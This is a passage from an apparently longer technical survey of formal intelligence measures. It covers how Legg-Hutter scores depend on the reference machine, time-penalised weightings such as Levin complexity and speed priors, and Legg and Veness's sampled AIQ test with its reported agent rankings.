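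Leike and Hutter also construct an environment that leads two agents to a situation where they act differently, then gives full reward forever to one and nothing to the other. They use it to prove that no policy does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. A reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight ranks the first agent higher, and one that gives nearly all the weight to the same environment with the rewards swapped ranks the second higher. This works for any two agents that act differently while rewards still count.

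A reference machine can also give all agents the same score. Leike and Hutter construct one for the case where only the first *m* steps count and the agent has two possible actions at each step. Every program starts with *m* extra bits that determine which of the agent's actions to flip before the environment receives them. Across all programs, every sequence of actions then has the same expected result. Hibbard had suggested looking for such a machine in 2008. Leike and Hutter's version counts every program, whereas the original measure counts each environment once.

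These results show that bad machines exist but don't show that they are common. Leike and Hutter call their bad machines unnatural, but they have no definition of a natural machine that would exclude them.

### Reversing the rewards

Scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, because replacing every reward *r* with 1 − *r* turns an agent that minimises reward into one that maximises it. The agent with the lowest score therefore needs as much skill as AIXI. An incompetent agent scores somewhere in between, at a point that depends on the reference machine.

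Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, use the symmetry between rewards and punishments to narrow the choice of reference machine. They allow rewards from −1 to 1 and treat negative rewards as punishments. Every environment has a mirror image in which all rewards have the opposite sign. Every agent also has a mirror image, which acts as the original agent would if the sign of every reward it received were reversed. An agent's value in a mirrored environment is the negative of its mirror image's value in the original environment.

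A machine is symmetric if every environment has the same complexity as its mirror image, which is the same environment with the rewards reversed. Alexander and Hutter show how to make any universal machine symmetric, given a suitable way of encoding histories. They add a bit to the start of each program, and one value of that bit reverses the rewards. On a symmetric machine, if an agent scores 0.4, its mirror image scores −0.4. An agent that ignores rewards is its own mirror image, so it must score 0.

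The two-button game shows why this is useful. Pressing left gives a reward of 1/2, then 1/4, and so on, so an agent that always presses left earns 1 without learning anything. In the mirrored game it loses 1, so its total is 0 if the two games have equal weights. An agent that tries left once, and continues only if it gets a reward, earns 1 in the first game and loses 1/2 in the second. Its total is positive because it responds to rewards.

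A negative score may not mean low intelligence, since a person who answers every question wrong on a true-false test probably knows the answers. Alexander and Hutter therefore consider the absolute value of the score an equally valid measure, which reflects how consistently an agent pushes its reward in either direction. They also construct a symmetric machine on which no program can always determine whether an agent's score is positive or negative, and leave open whether any symmetric machine avoids this problem.

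Symmetry fixes the score's zero point but leaves most of the choice of reference machine open. If Hibbard's chess machine were made symmetric, chess and its mirror image would each have a two-bit program, and together they would still have half the weight. Alexander and Hutter set a similar exercise on renaming actions, which leads to reference machines under which an agent's score stays the same when its actions are relabelled. This also rules out only one kind of arbitrary preference.

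### Why a measure needs some bias

Perhaps a measure could avoid favouring any environment. Hibbard tested this with finite-state machines, simple computers with a fixed number of states. Each machine has a table that gives the next state, the observation and the reward for each combination of state and action. He gave equal weight to all machines with the same number of states, but included only those that never return to an earlier state during a test. He justified this restriction by arguing that the second law of thermodynamics implies that the universe never exactly repeats a state.

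Under these conditions every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0 and 1, a chess grandmaster and an agent that always repeats the same action both score 0.5. To prove this, Hibbard pairs each machine that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state with an otherwise identical machine that gives 0. An agent behaves the same way in both until it reaches that state, and it never returns there to use what it learned. Each reward is therefore equally common across all the machines at every step.

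In such a collection, agents cannot predict the future from the past, so learning is useless. Hibbard concludes that a useful measure has to favour environments where such prediction is possible. It also has to constrain the machine so that no single environment dominates. The journal version, *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2011), keeps both points.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, argue that experience alone cannot supply this bias. Suppose an unknown function takes and returns whole numbers from 0 to 18, and a learner has seen it return 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit, and each possible output for 0 occurs in exactly one in 19 of them. The data therefore don't favour 0, even though it seems the natural guess. Past success with similar guesses doesn't help,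 because the same counting applies to a sequence of problems.

In his own proposal, Hibbard accepts a bias and tries to choose a sensible one. He would write the environments in an ordinary programming language, with lower and upper limits on program length. The lower limit stops a few tiny programs from dominating the score. The upper limit keeps the number of environments finite, so complex environments could have more weight than simple ones. Actions and observations would be numbers, because numerical programs tend to respond to similar actions in similar ways, as the physical world does. This is a reasonable design for a test, but its scores still depend on the language and the limits.

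### Can the dependence be removed?

None of the proposed remedies makes the score independent of the reference machine. Requiring a small machine limits the dependence, and a convention settles which machine to use. Averaging over machines replaces the choice of machine with another choice, and background knowledge reduces the machine's effect in prediction.

Choosing a machine with a very short description leaves less room for hidden preferences, but the length of the description depends on the language it is written in. Leike and Hutter consider requiring short interpreters in both directions between the chosen machine and some reference machine, but object that this just moves the choice to the reference machine. The limit on interpreter length would also have to be very strict. With ε = 0.001, a machine with a dogmatic prior can run the ordinary machine's programs with about 10 extra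 bits. The interpreter in the other direction has to describe π, which takes little space if π is "always press left". To guarantee that no score changes by more than a factor of two, the interpreters could be at most one bit long.

Everyone could agree by convention to use one machine. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) suggests a fixed universal language with as little built-in information as possible. It does so in a critique of AI researcher François Chollet's different formal definition of intelligence, in which the supposedly innocent constant also has large effects. Agreement would make scores comparable and stop developers from picking a language that suits their own system, but it wouldn't make the ranking more correct. Genewein and colleagues call the universal weighting "not an arbitrary choice", which is fair for the rule that each extra bit halves the weight, but that rule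 doesn't determine which machine is used to count the bits. A later section considers whether a statute could fix the machine.

Some researchers prefer to use the score's dependence on the reference machine. *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation* (2013) treats the machine as a convenient place to put prior information, and Alexander and Hutter suggest measuring chess intelligence on a machine where chess environments are easy to program. Such a score can be useful, but it measures ability in a chosen field.

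In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller looked for a way to weight reference machines so that one could average over them. He compares an ordinary computer with an unnatural one that has a one-bit program for a string of a million random bits. The unnatural computer can imitate the ordinary one after one extra bit, but the ordinary one needs about a million bits to imitate the unnatural one. If unnatural computers are generally hard to imitate, a random walk that moves from each computer to one it imitates should spend most of its time among the natural ones.

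Müller proved that the walk has no long-run frequencies to use as weights, because it can drift along an endless chain of computers, each of which almost always imitates the next. He also gives a more general reason for the failure. Swapping the names of the output strings produces an equally good set of computers, and he argues that this ambiguity will affect any attempt to remove the dependence on the reference machine. The method works for some restricted sets of computers, but someone has to choose the set.

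Averaging over machines with hand-picked weights doesn't help either. An agent's average score across many machines equals its score under the average of those machines' weightings, which is itself another weighting. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) proves a stronger result for sequence prediction. Every weighted mixture of all the universal priors is itself a universal prior, and every universal prior, even a badly skewed one, is such a mixture.

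**Knowledge of our world.** Measuring complexity relative to an encyclopedia, as in the previous section, might also make the choice of machine matter less. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that putting existing scientific knowledge in front of a short sequence makes it a long one, and that predictions for long sequences depend little on the machine. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) makes the same suggestion, but claims only that this makes the choice among "reasonable" machines matter less.

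Ebtekar and colleagues develop this idea into a defence of universal induction. They give the machine a store of everything the observer can consult, which they call an information vantage point. A program that fetches *Hamlet* from the store can be very short, even though the play is long. They prove a limit on how far a rival predictor can beat Solomonoff induction with this store. The limit is the amount of information about the data that the rival's code contains and the store lacks, plus a constant that depends on the machine. They argue that the choice of machine then matters little, since the store can contain an interpreter for any better machine the observer has.

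The theorem is about prediction, so it doesn't rule out Leike and Hutter's bad cases, which arise when an agent has to act. It doesn't rule out Hibbard's construction either, because a machine can run chess on the program "1" whatever is in the store. For an intelligence score, the store would work like the encyclopedia and give familiar tasks more weight. This is a better way to set the weights than using an arbitrary language, but someone would still have to choose both the store and the machine, and an unchanged agent's score could change whenever the store was updated.

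## Measures that charge for computation time

Fixing the reference machine determines the length of every program, but the Legg-Hutter score is still uncomputable because there is no limit on how long the shortest program for an environment can run. Most computable versions therefore give an environment less weight the longer its program is and the longer that program takes to run. They do this in several ways, which don't always rank agents in the same order.

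### Step limits and Levin complexity

A hard limit on the number of steps, such as a million, makes complexity computable. But it excludes any program that needs one more step, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) point out in *Measuring universal intelligence* that any such limit is an arbitrary constant.

Levin complexity, written Kt, has no cut-off:

Kt(x) = the minimum, over all programs *p* that print *x*, of (length of *p* in bits) + log₂(running time of *p* in steps)

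Doubling a program's running time raises its score as much as adding one bit to its length. A 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps scores 30, and so does a 25-bit program that takes 32 steps. For long programs, running time adds relatively little. If a 1,000-bit program needs a trillion steps to print the first million binary digits of π, it scores about 1,040, while a program that stores the digits scores over a million.

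Kt is computable because its penalty for running time limits the search. A program that simply prints a stored copy of *x* has some score *c*, so Kt(x) is at most *c*. A program with a lower score must have fewer than *c* bits, and if it has *l* bits it must finish in fewer than 2^(c−l) steps. The search therefore covers a finite number of programs, each run for a finite time. K has no penalty for running time, so it puts no such limit on how long each program must be run.

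Levin's search method runs candidate programs in phases. In phase *i*, it runs every program of length *l* ≤ *i* bits for 2^(i−l) steps, so a program that is one bit longer gets half the time. A program finishes in phase 30 if its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time is 30. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, calculate that the first *k* phases take 2^(k+1)·(k − 1) + 2 steps. For *k* = 30 that is about 62 billion steps, which would take an ordinary computer perhaps a minute. For *k* = 300 it is about 10⁹³.

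For short patterns, Kt seems to track what people find difficult. In the late 1990s, Hernández-Orallo used it to grade the difficulty of letter series in a test called the C-test. The series a, d, g, j (next letter m) has a Kt of 9, and a, a, z, c, y, e, x (next letter g), which interleaves two series, has a Kt of 12. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe report that people's C-test results correlated highly with their results on a standard IQ test. They also report that specialised programs later did reasonably well on some typical IQ tests, and they concluded that series like these test only part of intelligence.

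### Environments that never stop

A program that prints a string finishes, but an environment goes on responding for as long as the agent acts, so its total running time is infinite. Averaging the time per response doesn't solve the problem, according to Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, because there are many ways to average over an infinite interaction and the average may not converge. They charge for the slowest response instead:

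Ktmax(μ, n) = the minimum, over all programs *p* for the environment μ, of (length of *p*) + log₂(the longest time *p* takes over any of its first *n* responses)

The longest time is the maximum over every sequence of actions an agent could take. The limit *n* matters because some reasonable environments get slower without bound. For example, if the reward at step *i* depends on whether *i* is prime, the calculation takes longer as *i* grows. Without a limit, this environment would have infinite complexity and no weight.

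No general test can tell whether two programs behave alike forever, so under a strict reading of the definition, it is still not always possible to determine which programs belong to μ. Treating programs as the same environment when they agree over the first *n* interactions solves this problem, but checking that agreement can be impractical, since with two buttons and *n* = 100 there are about 10³⁰ sequences of actions. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention that a tester could instead admit only environments with a provable maximum response time.

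Schaul and colleagues account for computation time differently. They assume that every environment ends after a finite number of interactions, and they add the logarithm of the expected computation time for one complete episode to the length of the environment's description. That time can depend on the agent's actions, so they measure it with an agent that acts at random. A physical simulation, for example, takes longer to compute when the agent jumps into a liquid than when it stands still.

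The two charges can differ a lot. Suppose an environment with two buttons responds in 4 steps, except that one particular sequence of 20 presses triggers a response of about a million steps (2²⁰). The charge for the slowest response is 20 bits. A random agent almost never finds the sequence, so its expected time for a 20-press episode is about 81 steps, and the charge is just over 6 bits. The second rule therefore gives the environment about 13,000 times as much weight, although any agent good enough to find the sequence will trigger the slow response.

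### Speed priors

Kt considers only the cheapest program for each string. A speed prior adds up all of them, and gives little weight to whatever takes long to compute. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the first one in 2002, and Filan and colleagues proposed a variant. Writing *l* for a program's length and *t* for its running time, the two priors give a string these weights:

- Schmidhuber's prior: the sum of 2^(−2l)/t over all programs that print the string (up to a constant factor)
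- The variant: the sum of 2^(−l)/t over the same programs

Each term in the variant is 2 to the power of minus the program's Kt value. Schmidhuber's prior counts length twice, so running time matters less in comparison. If a 20-bit program runs for about a million steps (2²⁰) and a 30-bit program runs for 64, the variant gives the faster program 16 times the weight of the slower one, while Schmidhuber's prior gives the slower one 64 times the weight of the faster.

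In both priors, the strings that no program can compute within *t* steps have a total weight of at most about 1/*t*. In the variant, this is because every program for such a string takes more than *t* steps, so its term is less than 2^(−*l*)/*t*, and the values of 2^(−*l*) add up to at most 1. All the strings that take over a million steps to compute therefore together have less than a millionth of the weight. A prior that weights programs by length alone has no such limit.

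Filan and colleagues proved bounds on the prediction errors of these priors. If a sequence involves no chance and some program produces its first *n* symbols in polynomial time (at most some fixed power of *n*), a predictor using either prior makes a number of errors that grows only logarithmically with *n*. For sequences that do involve chance, the variant's expected loss exceeds that of a predictor who knows the true probabilities by at most order √(n log n), provided a program can estimate those probabilities in polynomial time. The paper leaves this case open for Schmidhuber's prior. Its double penalty for length roughly squares the probability of the data, and the bound becomes useless when new random symbols keep arriving.

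The variant has the better guarantee, but it takes much longer to approximate with known methods. Filan and colleagues show how to approximate Schmidhuber's prior to any chosen relative error in time exponential in the length of the string. Their method for the variant takes doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. After *k* phases of Levin's search, the programs not yet counted can add at most 2^(−k) to Schmidhuber's prior. In the variant, programs longer than *k* bits could still add about 1/*k* in total. If a string's true weight is 1/1,024 and an error of 1% is acceptable, Schmidhuber's prior needs 17 phases and about 4 million steps, while the method for the variant needs about 200,000 phases and more than 2^200,000 steps. A faster method may exist, since Filan and colleagues left a gap between their upper and lower bounds.

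They did prove that no method computes either prior in polynomial time, even approximately.

1. Suppose that a program could approximate the prior in polynomial time.
2. Build a sequence by asking at each step which symbol the approximation considers less likely, and printing that one.
3. This procedure also runs in polynomial time, so a predictor using the prior should make very few errors on the sequence.
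4. But the sequence always does the opposite of what the predictor expects, so the predictor is wrong every time.

The same argument applies to any predictor that can learn every polynomial-time sequence. Filan and colleagues contrast their prior with a method that Vladimir Vovk published in 1989, which does run in polynomial time. Users of Vovk's method must choose limits on time and information in advance, and its guarantee covers only sequences within those limits. A hard step limit involves much the same trade-off between running time and coverage.

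A quantum computer would speed up the calculation, but the time required would still grow exponentially with the length of the string. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (Catt and Hutter, 2020) restricts Schmidhuber's prior to programs of the same length as the string and a limited number of phases. For a string of *n* bits, computing this restricted version takes time of order n⁴·2ⁿ on an ordinary computer and n⁴·2^(n/2) on a quantum computer. At 100 bits, ignoring constant factors, a quantum computer would need about 10²³ operations instead of 10³⁸. The restricted version is also not guaranteed to be close to the full prior.

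These results are about predicting strings. Schaul and colleagues suggest using the speed prior in the Legg-Hutter formula, which would mean assigning the weights to environments and also running the agent in each one. Catt and Hutter estimate the computation time for a version of AIXI that uses their shortened prior. With two actions, two possible one-bit responses and a 20-step plan, their formula gives about 10²³ operations for a single action, again ignoring constants.

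### What makes a score computable

A computable weight such as Kt removes only one of the four obstacles to computing the Legg-Hutter score. The tester still has to bound the weight missing from a partial sum, end the interaction and identify the valid environments. The following rules remove all four.

One explicit rule generates a program by drawing symbols one at a time, with known probabilities, until an end symbol appears. A program's weight is the probability of drawing it, so there is no need to search for the shortest program. The weights sum to exactly 1, and the share belonging to programs longer than any given length *L* is easy to calculate. If an environment has several programs, its weight is the sum of theirs.

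A measure can limit each response to *T* computation steps. If a program hasn't responded by then, the tester stops it and supplies a fixed response, such as a reward of 0. Every program then counts as a valid environment, so the tester doesn't have to solve the halting problem.

Every reward lies between 0 and 1 and is discounted by a factor γ per step. If the tester also scales the discounted total so that it can't exceed 1, rewards after step *m* can add at most γ^m to an agent's value in an environment.

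To calculate the score, run the agent on every program of up to *L* symbols for *m* steps each, multiply each result by the program's weight, and add them up. The answer is too low by at most

(total weight of programs longer than *L*) + γ^m

Increasing *L* and *m* makes both terms arbitrarily small, so the score can be computed to within any chosen error. This assumes that an algorithm can also compute the agent's choices, since the test would never finish if the agent took forever to choose a move.

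The rules don't penalize computation time below the step limit, but a tester can add a penalty by dividing each program's weight by its longest response time. The step limit can favour some agents over others. If a program is slow whatever the agent does, the limit affects every agent equally. But in the environment with the secret sequence of 20 presses, only an agent that finds the sequence triggers the limit, and it gets a reward of 0 where the original program might have given it 1.

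Hernández-Orallo and Dowe make the calculation finite without a discount by using a finite set of environments, stopping after a fixed number of interactions and averaging the reward. They drop Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward because, with a total of at most 1, the average would approach zero as the number of interactions grew. Instead, they let each reward range from −1 to 1 and choose environments in which a random agent can expect 0. They acknowledge that the number of interactions affects which agents score well. A thousand interactions would usually be enough for an environment with a complexity of 5, but in a very complex one even a very intelligent agent might look random because it has seen too little.

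The calculation is still impractical. Suppose the language has ten equally likely symbols, one of which ends the program. The probability that the first 66 draws all miss the end symbol is 0.9⁶⁶, or just under 0.001. A tester who can tolerate an error of 0.001 from leaving out programs can therefore ignore those with more than 65 symbols before the end symbol. That still leaves about 10⁶² programs. Running them at a billion billion per second would take more than 10²⁶ times the age of the universe. Any real test has to use a sample, which introduces statistical error.

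### A reversed ranking

An example with invented numbers shows how much penalizing computation time can matter. Environment A has a 2-bit program that takes 1,024 steps per response, and environment B has a 5-bit program that takes 4. Agent 1 earns 0.9 in A and 0.2 in B, while agent 2 earns 0.2 in A and 0.9 in B.

By length alone, A has a weight of 2⁻² and B of 2⁻⁵, so A counts eight times as much as B. Dividing by the total weight gives agent 1 a score of (8 × 0.9 + 0.2)/9, or 0.82, and agent 2 a score of 0.28. Under Levin's rule, applied to the slowest response, A costs 2 + 10 = 12 and B costs 5 + 2 = 7. B now counts 32 times as much as A, and the scores are 0.22 and 0.88. The same calculation for the other weightings gives these results, which are equally invented:

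| Weighting | A's share of the weight | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 89% | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| Length, with a limit of 10,000 steps | 89% | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| Length, with a limit of 100 steps (A excluded) | 0% | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Length plus log₂ of time (Kt) | 3% | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Length counted twice, plus log₂ of time | 20% | 0.34 | 0.76 |

Each agent behaves the same in every row. Under Kt, the lead switches from one agent to the other when A takes 32 steps per response, because the two environments then have equal weights. The effect would usually be smaller with two agents that differ less, or with a larger set of environments with varied running times. But the example doesn't need a strange reference machine like those that Hibbard or Leike and Hutter constructed.

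A practical test would also depend on which programs people know. An environment's true Kt is a minimum over all programs for it, and finding that minimum can take impractically long, so testers would use the lowest value found so far. If someone discovered a 3-bit program for A that responds in 8 steps, the lowest known value for A would fall from 12 to 6. Agent 1 would then lead again, by 0.67 to 0.43, although neither agent had changed.

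The choice of reference machine matters as much as before, and it now affects running time as well as program length. Filan and colleagues assume that one universal machine can simulate another with a polynomial slowdown. If the slowdown squares the running time, a response that took 2²⁰ steps takes 2⁴⁰, which adds 20 bits to the time penalty.

### Charging the agent

All these weightings penalize environments that take longer to compute. The Legg-Hutter score ignores the agent's own computing time, so two agents that always choose the same actions get the same score, even if one takes a second per move and the other takes a century.

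Hernández-Orallo and Dowe question whether a very slow agent can be as intelligent as a quick one that gets the same results. They note that psychologists separate tests of speed from tests of what a person can do regardless of speed, and usually count intelligence tests among the second kind, because some people can't solve certain problems however long they have. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe still think it is a strong assumption that intelligence doesn't depend on time. Some systems give a reasonable answer quickly and a better one later, and a single untimed result doesn't show this difference. *A General Theory of Intelligence* goes further and treats coping with insufficient knowledge and resources as a defining feature of intelligence. Legg and Hutter reject that view, as their example of the clever rat shows.

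Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, defines two measures. "Pragmatic general intelligence" is an agent's expected performance across goals and environments drawn from chosen distributions, which need not favour short programs. "Efficient pragmatic general intelligence" normalises that performance by the computing resources the agent uses to achieve each goal. A later restatement, *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), combines time, memory and energy into one quantity for simplicity. Anyone applying the measure would have to decide how to weight these resources against each other.

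Schaul and colleagues call this kind of weighting "seriously flawed" because a "hyperactive" agent can exploit it by acting randomly and very fast. If a random agent earns a reward of 0.5 with one unit of computing and a careful agent earns 0.95 with a hundred, dividing reward by computing gives 0.5 and 0.0095, so the random agent scores more than 50 times higher. Schaul and colleagues prefer to give every agent the same time budget and compare the rewards, and they suggest counting processor instructions so that the result doesn't depend on the hardware.

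A tester who fixes a budget must still choose its size. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that calling a system general has no stable meaning without a stated budget, because performance changes with the resources available, sometimes in jumps. Suppose one agent scores 0.6 with one unit of computing and 0.65 with a hundred, while another scores 0.2 and 0.95. Which agent is better depends on the budget, and reporting both pairs of scores would tell people more than any ratio could. *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) includes efficient use of computing and data in its score, partly to encourage researchers to find methods that don't need unlimited amounts of either. That aim is reasonable for a research prize, but the score then mixes what a system can do with how much computing and data it uses.

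**Energy.** Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, charges the agent for power. He replaces the uncomputable Legg-Hutter score with *I*, a weighted sum of results on a finite list of tasks, and divides the system's power use by it. A lower figure is better. He then derives a physical minimum for this ratio:

1. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.
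2. A system that needs *N* irreversible bit operations, on hardware that multiplies the minimum cost by a factor *F*, uses F·N·kT ln 2 joules. Dividing by the running time τ gives its power.
3. Perrier assumes that *I* is at most α·N for some constant α, so that each irreversible operation yields a limited amount of intelligence.
4. Power divided by *I* is therefore at least F·kT ln 2/(α·τ).

Over a fixed time, a system can lower this minimum only with less wasteful hardware (a smaller *F*) or an algorithm that gets more out of each operation (a larger α). The derivation depends on the third step, and Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how far the link between intelligence and irreversible computing generalises. His ratio has the same weakness as Goertzel's. A device that scores 0.01 on a milliwatt uses 0.1 watts per unit of intelligence, while a system that scores 0.9 on a kilowatt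 uses about 1,100 watts per unit. The ratio is useful for comparing hardware that runs the same algorithm, but it is a poor measure of what a system can do.

### Games with a time budget

Schaul and colleagues propose a benchmark made entirely of games that penalizes the environment's computation time and limits the agent's. They define a game as a formal system with rules and a quantifiable outcome that an agent can affect through its actions. Games usually run quickly and interest many people, and the games industry produces many of them. Schaul and colleagues accept that excluding all other environments makes the benchmark less general.

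Each agent gets a total time budget for a game and divides it between a learning phase, in which rewards don't count, and an evaluation phase. The agent decides when to switch to the evaluation phase and can't switch back. The game restarts at the switch so that an agent can't switch just before an expected win. The agent's score is its average reward over the episodes it completes in the evaluation phase, or 0 if it never switches.

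This design removes two incentives to cheat. If the score were a sum, an agent could raise it by playing a huge number of careless games. If the score measured improvement from early games to later ones, an agent could raise it by playing badly at first. The two phases also make it fairer to compare different kinds of agent. One that reasons but doesn't learn can skip the learning phase, while one that evolves its strategy by trial and error can use most of its time there.

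Schaul and colleagues would also prefer games that continue as if the agent had passed when it hasn't decided in time. Slow thinking then lowers the agent's score a lot in a game of reflexes and only a little in a game where nothing happens for a while. This seems better than a single exchange rate between time and reward, although whoever writes each game still decides how fast it runs.

### Should slow environments count for less?

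The online essay *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* argues that a measure of intelligence must be checkable with limited computing. Human intelligence developed through natural selection, and nature, as far as anyone knows, has only limited computing resources. According to the essay, if selection could pick out intelligence with those resources, they must be enough to measure it. The Legg-Hutter measure fails this test because the longest running time among halting programs of *l* bits grows faster than any computable function of *l*. Weights that halve with each extra bit shrink too slowly to offset this growth, so the average running time of a program drawn with these weights is infinite.

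The argument from evolution establishes only that some useful abilities can be compared with little computation in some environments. Selection compared organisms in the surroundings where they lived, and it favoured reproduction, which is only loosely related to success across all computable environments. The essay suggests replacing the weighting with the closest one that allows efficient prediction, but its author isn't convinced that this would be conceptually correct.

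A simpler argument for a time limit, which doesn't depend on evolution, is that nobody can use a test that never finishes. This justifies leaving out environments that are too slow to run, but it doesn't justify giving an environment that takes a minute per response a sixtieth of the weight of one that takes a second when the tester could easily run both.

The main objection to Kt and the speed priors is that this discount creates a resource bias, a tendency to favour environments that need little computing, which would make it hard to tell very capable agents apart. In chess, for example, the opponent is part of the environment, so its thinking time counts as the environment's running time. Suppose two chess environments have programs of equal length, but one opponent examines a thousand positions per move and the other examines a billion. At one step per position, Kt gives the environment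 with the stronger opponent a millionth of the weight of the other. Two agents that both beat the weaker opponent would get almost the same score, even if only one of them could beat the stronger opponent.

An environment's computation time, however, doesn't reliably show how hard it is for an agent. An environment can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, show the product and reward the agent for finding the primes, which is very hard for any known method on an ordinary computer. Another can calculate for an hour and then give full reward whatever the agent does. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe make a similar point about program length. They describe an environment whose only complicated part can be reached by just one exact sequence of actions, so almost every agent finds the environment easy.

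A time charge therefore keeps the many hard problems that are quick to set and whose answers are quick to check. It discounts problems where the environment itself has to do a lot of computation, such as acting as a strong opponent or simulating in detail how a drug affects a body, and these include many of the tasks people most want to know about.

A hard limit of a billion steps, with no other penalty for time, would instead give both chess opponents the same weight and exclude any opponent that needed two billion. Testers can at least set the limit to match their available computing power, and could raise it as computers get faster. Scores from before and after such a change would not be comparable unless someone retested the old agents.

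## Estimating the score by sampling environments

The exact calculation in the previous section needed about 10⁶² programs. A tester can avoid this by drawing a random sample, as a pollster avoids asking every voter. Legg and Veness built such a test from the Legg-Hutter measure in 2011 and called it the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. (Pereyda and Holder (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, use the same abbreviation for a different measure.)

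### Random programs as environments

The procedure has five steps.

1. Draw a program at random, one symbol at a time, until the end-of-program symbol comes up.
2. If the program can't serve as an environment, discard it and draw another.
3. Let the agent interact with the program for a fixed number of cycles, such as 100,000.
4. Record the agent's average reward per cycle.
5. Repeat this for *N* programs and average the *N* results.

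None of these steps requires computing K. As in the computable score of the previous section, a program's weight is its probability of being drawn, and an environment's weight is the sum of its programs' weights. Simple environments are therefore already drawn more often, so also weighting the results by program length would count simplicity twice.

Sampling saves a lot of computation. Legg and Veness note that finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program for the C-test, the letter-series test described earlier, required running over 2 trillion programs. The drawback is that the tester learns only the length of one program for an environment, not the environment's complexity.

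Legg and Veness chose BF, a tiny programming language by Urban Müller, for the reference machine. Its eight instructions move a pointer left or right along a tape of memory cells, raise or lower the number in the current cell, read input, write output, and begin or end a loop. They added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments can involve chance. Each environment program reads the agent's latest and earlier actions from an input tape. The first symbol it writes becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to +100, and the next becomes the observation.

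For example, the program ",.." reads the agent's latest action and writes it twice. With five symbols, 0 to 4, and evenly spaced rewards, action 4 earns +100 and action 0 earns −100. An extra bit at the start of every program determines whether its rewards change sign, as in Alexander and Hutter's later symmetric machines. An agent that always chooses 4 therefore averages 0 over the two versions of this program.

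The test discards programs that lack an instruction to read or to write, and programs that take more than 1,000 steps in any cycle. A cycle ends when a program would write more output than the cycle needs, which stops many programs that would otherwise keep running. About 90% of programs stay within the step limit. The test also deletes pointless code, such as an instruction to add one followed by an instruction to subtract one.

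These rules get around all four obstacles to computing the Legg-Hutter score. Sampling avoids computing the weights and the infinite sum, the fixed number of cycles ends the interaction, and the step limit determines which programs count. Legg and Veness considered discounting later rewards instead of fixing the number of cycles, but that would give the least weight to the cycles in which the agent has learned the most.

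### Getting more out of each program

Halving the typical error of an average over random programs requires four times as many programs. Legg and Veness used three statistical techniques to reduce the number they needed.

**Stratified sampling** divides the programs into groups, here by length and by whether they contain certain patterns of symbols. The tester needs to know what share of all programs each group represents. Suppose group A holds 40% of programs and the agent averages 20 there, while group B holds 60% and the agent averages 70. The estimate is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 70 = 50, however many programs the tester draws from each group. The tester can therefore draw more from the groups where results vary most. The best number to draw from each group is proportional to its share multiplied by the standard deviation of its results, which the test estimates as it runs. When Legg and Veness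 tested one of their learning agents, this method cut the proportion of sampled programs with ten symbols or fewer from almost 40% to 20%. They estimated the overall gain at roughly a factor of four.

**Common random numbers** means comparing two agents on the same programs, so that neither gets an easier sample. If each agent's results have a standard deviation of 50 and the two agents' results have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the difference is 500 per program, compared with 5,000 for separate samples. A shared sample therefore estimates the difference as precisely as separate samples ten times its size.

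**Antithetic variates** are pairs of measurements that tend to err in opposite directions. Legg and Veness ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed. If an agent ignores rewards, a high score in one run tends to come with a low score in the other, so the average converges quickly. A learning agent can score well in both runs, so the errors cancel less. For most agents, the gain was less than a factor of 1.5.

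### The agents and their scores

Legg and Veness tested six agents, listed here from the lowest score to the highest in trials of 100,000 cycles.

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | Picks every action with equal probability |
| Freq | Usually picks the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of how valuable each action seems in each situation |
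| Q(λ) | Does the same, but also gives earlier actions credit for a reward |
| HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ) but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and simulating possible futures |

The Random agent scored 0, as expected. Legg and Veness presented the other scores as a graph, with error bars showing approximate 95% confidence intervals. They used the best settings they found for each agent and 10,000 programs per test, except for MC-AIXI, which needs much more computation.

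In shorter trials every agent scored lower, because it had less time to learn. The order stayed the same apart from MC-AIXI, which lost its lead. Its complex model seems to learn slowly, and Legg and Veness's first attempts to make it do equally well in short trials failed. Which agent ranks first therefore depends on a setting the tester chooses, as it did for the slow starter in the two-button game.

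Two settings control MC-AIXI's power. Search effort is the number of futures it simulates before each action, and context depth limits the size of the model it can learn. In trials of 50,000 cycles, more search effort consistently raised the score. The effect of more context seemed to level off at a depth of 8, but the error bars were too wide to be sure. Legg and Veness suggest that a deeper context might help only in longer trials.

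Legg and Veness also varied the test itself. They tried 2, 10 and 20 symbols instead of 5, used more cells for observations, swapped the order of observation and reward, and raised the step limit. Larger sets of symbols slowed learning, but none of these changes affected the results qualitatively, and raising the step limit had no measurable effect. All of these were minor modifications of one language, BF. Legg and Veness acknowledge that BF gives them only one data point on how much the reference machine matters, but they are somewhat hopeful because it was the first and only one they tried.

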